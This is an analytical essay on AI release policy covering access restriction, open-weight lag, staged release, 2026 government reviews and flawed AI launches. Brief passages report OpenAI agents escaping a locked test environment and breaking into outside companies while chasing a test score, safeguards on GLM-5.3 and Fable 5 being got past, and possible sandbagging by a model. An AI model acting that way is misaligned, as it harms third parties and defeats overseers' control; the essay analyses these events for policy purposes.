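Commey modelled this question mathematically. In the model, a laboratory has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with almost none.

While access is restricted, other people look for substitutes. They may develop their own model, steal one, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or wait for a foreign company to publish something similar. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate. If the rate is *r* per year, the average wait is 1/*r* years, and the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is

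1 − e^(−rt).

His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for the large, scattered population of defenders. After one year of restriction, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.95), or about 61%, for the adversaries and 1 − e^(−0.70), or about 50%, for the defenders.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Have one after a year | Still lack one after a year |
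|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |

Immediate release would have given everyone the capability from the start. After a year, only the people in the last column would be better off because of it, so release helps defenders more than adversaries. This holds for any length of restriction, as long as adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do and the capability is equally useful to both groups.

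The result is sensitive to both conditions. Commey's baseline makes the capability slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 units against 0.95). Multiplying these values by the last column gives a gain of about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so most of the difference disappears. In another of his examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries (1.5 a year against 0.2), and release gives adversaries 3.7 times the gain it gives defenders.

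### The chance that a head start works

Commey also tests the policy of giving selected defenders access first. The head start works only if a defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

Let *m* be the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *t* the length of the window in years. The probability density for a defender finishing at time *x* is *m*e^(−*mx*), and the chance that the adversary still has nothing at that moment is e^(−*sx*). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment in the window gives

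∫₀ᵗ m e^(−mx) e^(−sx) dx = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

If *m* is 2, meaning that defenders take six months on average, and *s* stays at Commey's 0.95, a three-month window succeeds about 35% of the time and a one-year window about 64%. The values of *m* and *t* are only examples. With Commey's own deployment rate of 2.5, the figures are 42% and 70%.

Lengthening the window helps less and less. With *m* at 2, even an unlimited head start would succeed only 68% of the time, because the adversary sometimes finds a substitute first. Faster deployment raises that limit, so funding patching may help more than extra months of secrecy.

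Writing a security patch doesn't count as deploying it, because it protects users only once they have the update. Until then, a published patch can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

### Why these results don't settle the matter

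Neither calculation includes casual attackers, who would misuse a convenient tool but would never steal a model or train their own. Their substitution rate is close to zero, so after a year of restriction nearly all of them still lack the capability. Release therefore expands their access more than that of either group in the table. If there are many of them, or each does a lot of damage, restriction can be the better policy even though it delays defenders more than spies.

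Commey's full comparison of the four policies allows for this. At his baseline, the best choice is a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards comes a close second, controlled access third, and publication with almost no safeguards last. So the same rates that make release more useful to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries still favour waiting. (He warns against taking the 1.72 years as advice, because it lies close to the two-year maximum that he allowed.)

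Removable safeguards have a large effect on this ranking. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove them immediately, that they deter 62% of casual misuse, and that they make the model 13% less effective for defenders. Under these assumptions, the safeguards are clearly worth including, but a developer would do better to leave them out if they deterred few people and often blocked legitimate work.

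When the rates are uncertain, waiting has an advantage because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. Delay can also do permanent damage, however. If criminals steal records from a hospital that could have protected itself with the model, a later release won't recover those records.

The biggest weakness is that Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders take to find an adequate substitute. He therefore ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not the odds that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations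 with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one.

The model also treats attackers' and defenders' searches for a substitute as independent. In practice, the most obvious substitute is the next good open-weight model, which becomes available to both on the same day.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index and lists its findings over time in *Open-weight models*. Its cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The most recent general estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

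| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on December 3. The model was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November and 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows until the next open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

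The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In AISI's study, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short security tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, which are closer to what a real intruder does. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

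AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Suppose an equally good open model arrives after a fixed period and no attacker gets one sooner. At the illustrative deployment rate of 2 a year, a defender has a 49% chance of being ready after four months (1 − e^(−2 × 4/12)) and a 69% chance after seven. The extra three months are therefore quite valuable, but nearly a third of defenders would still not be ready.

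The real window may be longer or shorter than these figures suggest. Raschka points out that companies may have had equally strong private models before their public releases, and a company can give defenders early access to such a model. But a spy agency that steals a model doesn't have to wait for an open one. Commey therefore treats the lag between releases and the time a particular attacker needs as separate quantities.

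Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but they acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders. Their account supports both camps, because Glasswing's partners had several months to make repairs, but after that Anthropic's restrictions could no longer keep such abilities from attackers.

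### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can offer a hosted version of a model first, then give the weights to vetted organisations, and publish them later, rather than keeping them forever or publishing them on the first day. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2. Recent delays are much shorter. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it began offering the hosted version.

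GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of a release delayed for safety. Z.ai's page for it, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber abilities developed faster than the company had expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on August 14 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were released, and it published them later that month.

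Two weeks gives defenders very little time. With *m* at 2 and *s* at 0.95, the chance of a successful head start is about 7%. It rises to 62% if defenders need only two weeks on average, as maintainers did for the serious Mythos Preview flaws they did fix. The delay was more useful for testing than for patching, and Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that the testing did not produce strong safeguards.

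Commey would tie publication to results instead of a date. The developer would wait until defenders had tested their patches, covered the open-source software that others depend on, and helped organisations that can't make repairs themselves. It would also review the decision if something important changed, such as a foreign company publishing a comparable model. This is better than a fixed delay, because two weeks or two years can pass without anyone becoming safer. But the developer still needs a latest date or a rule for when to stop waiting, or slow defenders could postpone publication indefinitely.

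The tests between stages also have to cover what people will do to the model after publication. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess, before publishing a model, how others might retrain it for misuse. OpenAI did a version of this with gpt-oss by training it to be more dangerous and testing the result.

Giving the weights to a vetted group carries a risk that hosted access doesn't, because one leaked copy ends the staged release. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, whose release in March 2023 showed how hard it is to enforce limits on who may have the weights. A developer should therefore be nearly ready to publish the weights before it shares copies, or let partners use the model only on the developer's own servers.

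In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers in which developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The researchers found no commonly adopted standard for when an advanced model is safe enough to publish. Without one, a company can withhold a model's weights as too dangerous while a competitor publishes a similar model after minimal testing.

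## The case for outside approval and an agreed slowdown

A company that withholds a dangerous model loses money by waiting, but the delay protects people only until another company releases something similar. The company also makes money from a launch, while much of the harm may fall on people who never use the product, such as patients whose medical records a criminal steals using the model. For both reasons, some people think a developer should not be the only judge of whether its model is ready, though they disagree about how much power to give anyone else.

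| Policy | What the developer has to do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may let the government test a model first | Its own judgment |
| Mandatory approval | Pass outside tests before release | A regulator's refusal |
| Enforced wait | Leave a minimum time before using a new model to build the next | The waiting period |
| Ban | Not build certain systems at all | The law, for as long as it stands |

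Voluntary testing gives careful developers a second opinion but doesn't restrain careless ones. Mandatory approval applies to both, but it works only if regulators can tell safe models from dangerous ones. An enforced wait requires less judgment, because regulators only have to decide whether a model is much more capable than earlier ones. People who favour a ban doubt that any available test could show that the most powerful systems are safe.

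### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would decide whether a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government could help choose those partners.

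Under the order, the 30 days come before the limited release, so a full review could also delay access for the defenders who are supposed to get a head start. Some news reports, such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The accounting firm EY noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review, and that some opponents still feared voluntary reviews would lead to compulsory ones. Others thought the order was far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has since proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider.

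### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The agencies were still designing the voluntary scheme when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of the models' June 9 launch. According to Quartz, researchers had found a possible jailbreak and officials were alarmed. Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to separate users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

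As far as outsiders know, the department acted on the researchers' report, not on its own tests. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). This argument is about marginal risk and can hold even if the jailbreak was real.

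Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline for longer, even though it was the version with more safeguards. That order makes some sense if officials trusted checks on users more than safeguards that somebody might have broken.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had limited at the request of two White House offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

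About 20 customers got access. OpenAI shared their names with the government, which gave feedback. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

Most of what is public about the testing comes from OpenAI. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the company had used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own system in search of weaknesses, and planned two more weeks of testing by people. When OpenAI tried Sol on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

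Officials had previewed Sol's abilities, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant agency had tested and approved it. General release followed in July. The government did not publish what the agencies tried or found, so outsiders cannot tell whether they examined Sol carefully and found nothing serious or hardly examined it at all.

The review also covered only who could use a finished model. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Controls on customers do not prevent such accidents inside the developer's own operations.

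### The September accord

On September 29, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it and made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

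The accord had no deadlines until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

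These steps are useful, but they fall far short of outside approval. The companies will hire their auditors a month before their internal standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Amodei's case for mandatory approval

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a stronger system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. He compares advanced AI to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He had previously supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, because he thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. Mythos Preview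 convinced him that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules.

Under his June proposal, a qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the risk was unacceptable. Either a public agency or government-inspected private firms could do the testing. To limit political abuse, the government could block releases only over those four dangers, and there would be protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

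In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let the authorities block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, compares these evaluators to bank supervisors.

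Embedded evaluators would have far longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. They could see early results and ask why a team had dropped a test. But people who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook, so evaluators would need an employer, a salary and career prospects that don't depend on the company.

### Slowing the whole field

A regulator that judges one model at a time may still fall behind if models improve too quickly. On July 28, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary,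 rather than an immediate slowdown.

They had good reason to ask early, because a slowdown that binds competitors needs ways to measure capability and check compliance, and governments can't invent these in the middle of a crisis. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that without this groundwork, countries will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI supported the effort as a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman, shaken by the Hugging Face break-in, said the world might have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

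#### How much a waiting period would slow development

Amodei's November plan would bar a company, for 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The company could still release and sell the model during that time. The restriction is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

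A simple calculation shows when the rule would matter. Suppose that the next model needs *R* days of research at the current speed, and that the new model would make researchers *k* times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes *R*/*k* days. With a wait of *w* days, researchers work at the old speed for *w* days and then finish the remaining *R* − *w* days of work at the new speed. If *R* is at least as large as *w*, the extra time is

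w + (R − w)/k − R/k = w(1 − 1/k).

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule would slow progress very little while AI contributes little to research, and much more if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. This is an advantage over a fixed pause. But somebody would have to decide what counts as "significantly greater" capability, and a developer might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. The time is also wasted unless people use it to study the new model.

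Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. These sacrifices are large enough to take seriously, though the company can reverse all of these steps.

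#### Bans

A ban is the natural policy for someone who thinks that a failure could be irreversible and that tests can't rule it out. OpenAI has admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging, which gives this view some support, since passing the tests could then create false confidence. In 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

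Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that people would lose great benefits, and that developers can build AI safely. A ban also has to define the forbidden system before anyone has built one. Developers can work around a definition that is too narrow, and one that is too broad covers useful systems already on sale. These difficulties are serious, but only Amodei's claim that developers can build AI safely answers the main argument for a ban, and he offers it as a belief.

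### The case against outside control

OpenAI accepted the Sol restrictions but wrote that it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". It wanted a repeatable process for future releases. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A company that can't see the criteria doesn't know what to fix and has nowhere to appeal.

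Favouritism is a realistic worry too. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the Commerce directive, but without published criteria, Anthropic's competitors and customers could not rule it out.

These complaints are stronger against improvised decisions by officials than against approval under a clear law. Representative Lori Trahan, who criticised the Sol process for having "No law. No process. No oversight", co-wrote a bill to regulate AI.

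David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, objects more broadly that Amodei's plan is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes his criticism of a draft bill that treats any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit will cover smaller and smaller companies, and a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a start-up can.

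This is a good objection to that limit. Amodei's November plan partly answers it by covering only companies at or near the frontier, and legislators could raise the limit over time. Some supporters of regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

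Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability doesn't require an official to predict which model is dangerous, and it gives developers a reason to care about ordinary failures as well as extreme ones. It works less well if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or if nobody can trace an attack to a particular model.

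Delay also hurts security teams outside the approved group. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, a 30-day review that keeps defenders waiting would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time before those models catch up. Agencies could reduce the delay by testing the model while the first defenders use it.

This argument also applies between countries, since a slowdown in one helps its rivals. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson cited China when he opposed a moratorium. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up roughly 12% to 23% of it. The United States could probably keep its lead through one such delay, but not through a long series of them unless China slows down too. Amodei therefore wants talks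 with China on safety while the United States keeps its limits on chip exports.

### How to tell whether outside review works

Supporters of outside review need to show that it finds serious faults that developers miss, and the events of 2026 provide little evidence either way. The most suggestive case is the possible jailbreak that led to the Commerce directive. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but other researchers reported a problem within days of the launch. If the problem was serious, Anthropic's testing had missed something important, though Stamos's assessment suggests it may not have been serious.

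A fair comparison would require the company to record its findings before it saw the outsiders' results. Suppose that the company finds 40 faults, and that an outside team working separately finds 30, including 20 of the same ones. The outsiders have then added 10 faults to the company's list. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total:

total ≈ (company's faults × outsiders' faults) / faults found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

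Suppose a company finds 40 faults in a model and outside reviewers find 30, of which 20 were already on the company's list. The outsiders found half of the company's faults, so we can estimate that they found half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 60. The two teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. If 28 of the outsiders' 30 faults had already been on the company's list, the review would have added only two. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. For AI models it tends to give too low a total, because both teams will find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones. The reviewers would also need to grade each fault by severity, since a single way to get a working cyberattack from the model matters more than twenty rude answers.

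Another test is to hide known faults in some copies of a model, leave others unaltered, and see which ones the reviewers reject. This measures both correct rejections and false alarms, and the false alarms can easily outnumber the correct rejections. Suppose 5 of every 100 models have a dangerous fault that the developer missed, and reviewers catch 80% of these but wrongly block 10% of the safe models. They would stop 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones. That could still be worthwhile if the blocked developers lost a few weeks and the dangerous models could have caused a disaster, but not if the faults were minor.

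One way to judge outside review is to check how often it changed a release and whether the change fixed a fault that the developer had not reported. This would be more informative than comparing accidents after reviewed and unreviewed releases, which would be misleading because governments will review the most dangerous models first. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would provide some of the evidence on changes and faults by requiring developers to hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The National Security Agency can't publish the details of a classified test, but it could publish the number of serious faults it found that the developer had missed.

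## False information and fabricated images: were the faults known before launch?

Testers and outside reviewers can stop a bad launch only if its faults show up beforehand. Advocates of early release doubt that the important faults do, because they assume tests can't anticipate every failure. Launches that went wrong in public are a reasonable check on that assumption, because we can often find out what the developer knew at the time.

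### Why models state falsehoods fluently

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. The penalty for each word is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. This rewards the model for sounding like its sources, and only indirectly for being accurate. Thousands of documents name the capital of France, so the most likely word is also the true one. If only one document gives an obscure chemist's birthday, the model may learn that a date belongs in the sentence without learning which date. It then writes a plausible date as fluently as it would a correct one.

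A model could admit that it doesn't know, but many tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model whose best guess has a chance *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average by guessing, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

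If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Developers therefore have some control over how often their products guess, though more caution means fewer right answers, as OpenAI noted when it launched ChatGPT. In practice, assistants rarely decline. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, four assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions.

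Letting the model search the web helps, because it can take facts from a page. But it may misread the page, or the page may be wrong.

### Four launches from 2022 to 2024

In November 2022, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. The site warned that language models can make things up. Users soon produced authoritative-looking articles with invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days, though the model's weights stayed public. Two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the same fault and a similar warning. People were much more forgiving, probably because OpenAI hadn't presented it as a scientific tool.

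In February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard, a day before Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot. Only trusted testers could use Bard, but an advertisement showed it crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken such a picture in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google already knew that such models make mistakes, and apparently nobody had checked the advertisement. Bard was still prone to false answers when Google opened it to the public six weeks later as an experiment.

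A year later, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. It knew that image models tend to show a narrow range of people, and had tuned Gemini to show more variety. The tuning also applied where variety made no sense, so Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch and took six months to restore it, at first only for paying subscribers. It hadn't foreseen the fault, but a few requests for historical scenes would have exposed it.

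AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, had a much longer trial. Volunteers used an early version for a year before Google gave the summaries to all American users in May 2024. Within weeks, people were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. The system had treated a Reddit joke and a satirical article as fact. Google restricted the system's use of satire and forum posts, and said that even extensive testing was no substitute for millions of people making unusual searches. That is a fair point, since hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat before the launch, but Google could have tested, without involving the public, whether the system recognised jokes.

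### How often answers are wrong now

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report the latest large test of AI Overviews. They entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a public OpenAI collection in which physicians list what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. GPT-4.1 graded the AI Overviews against these lists and, on a sample, agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another.

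On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the summaries passed. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions made at least one. One such claim was that a patient should have blood tests every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days. Even among summaries that had passed the general check, 28% contained a claim the physicians had warned against. How safe the product looks therefore depends on how specific the test is. HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, but the main results held when the researchers used only the shorter ones. Google could run this test itself without exposing any users to the summaries.

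For everyday searches, the best evidence is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, or about 1.4 per summary. The pages didn't address most of these, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. The study measured whether the summaries matched their sources, so some unsupported claims may be true and some supported ones false.

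The broadcasters' study is still the broadest on news. Journalists in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025 and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems.

### Whether the rates have fallen

At first sight, chatbots have become much better at answering questions about elections. Fortune (2024) reported on a workshop that rated more than half of their answers inaccurate. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) put the share with a factual error at nearly 36%. In October 2026 another study found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). But the three studies asked different questions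 and judged the answers differently. The last one also found large differences between products, with Claude wrong or outdated about a third of the time and ChatGPT a tenth. (OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.)

Repeated tests are more informative. The BBC put questions to the same four assistants twice. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes how the AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* before and after Google upgraded the underlying model. The Decoder also reported on tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods.

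| Repeated test | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, two rounds published in 2025 | Answers with a significant problem | 51% | 37% |
| Oumi, October 2025 and February 2026 | Wrong AI Overviews | 15% | 9% |
| Oumi, same dates | Correct AI Overviews not fully backed by their links | 37% | 56% |
| NewsGuard, August 2024 and August 2025 | False claims that Perplexity repeated | None | Almost half |

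Errors on settled facts have probably become rarer, but the answers have become harder to check. The share of all summaries that were both correct and fully backed by their links fell from 54% in Oumi's first round (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% in its second (0.91 × 0.44).

Propagandists keep inventing new stories after a product has launched. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Compared with ordinary search results, chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often, and the summaries on search pages did so more often.

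### Why a warning label does little on a search page

Google prints "AI responses may include mistakes" under every summary. The label is the same on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help a reader decide which ones to check. At Oumi's later error rate of 9%, a reader would have to check about 11 summaries to catch one mistake. That would take a lot of reading, since the median summary in Xu and colleagues' audit cited eight pages.

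Checking the links may not show whether an answer is correct either. More than half of the correct answers in Oumi's second round lacked full support from their links, so a reader who rejected every answer without full support would reject many correct ones. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well a summary's sources supported it and how accurate it was. They also note that people rarely compare the summaries with their sources.

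The setting also matters. People who tried ChatGPT in 2022 chose to use an experimental chatbot, whereas someone who searches Google for a child's symptoms gets an AI summary above the other results, and NPR reports that users can't opt out.

### Grok's image editing

xAI made its chatbot Grok available on the social network X, where users could ask it to edit photographs of other people. The trouble followed an update to its image tools at the end of December 2025, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*. xAI offered the tools on X free of charge, with only a daily limit on use.

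People used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*).

xAI had good reason to expect this. It had offered a "spicy mode" for adult images since the previous summer, according to *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash over sexualized deepfakes*, and Kapoor and colleagues had warned about sexual images of real people in 2024. The arithmetic of rare failures is no excuse here, because a tester with one photograph could have found the problem in minutes.

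On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026), who could still make the images. The separate Grok app remained open to everyone (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). Five days later, xAI announced that it would block all users on X from editing real people into revealing clothing (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The European Commission said it would assess whether the changes protected people effectively. If xAI could build this block within a few weeks of the update, it could presumably have built it before.

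### Muse Image and other people's photographs

Meta launched its image generator Muse Image on July 7, 2026, inside its Meta AI chatbot. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a generated picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported criticism from privacy advocates and celebrities' representatives. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* reported that Meta had turned the feature on by default for public accounts and that their owners received no notice when somebody used their pictures.

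Meta withdrew the feature on July 10 and kept the rest of Muse Image. It said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). The withdrawal quickly stopped people from making new pictures, but the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) notes that withdrawing consent didn't remove pictures that people had already made.

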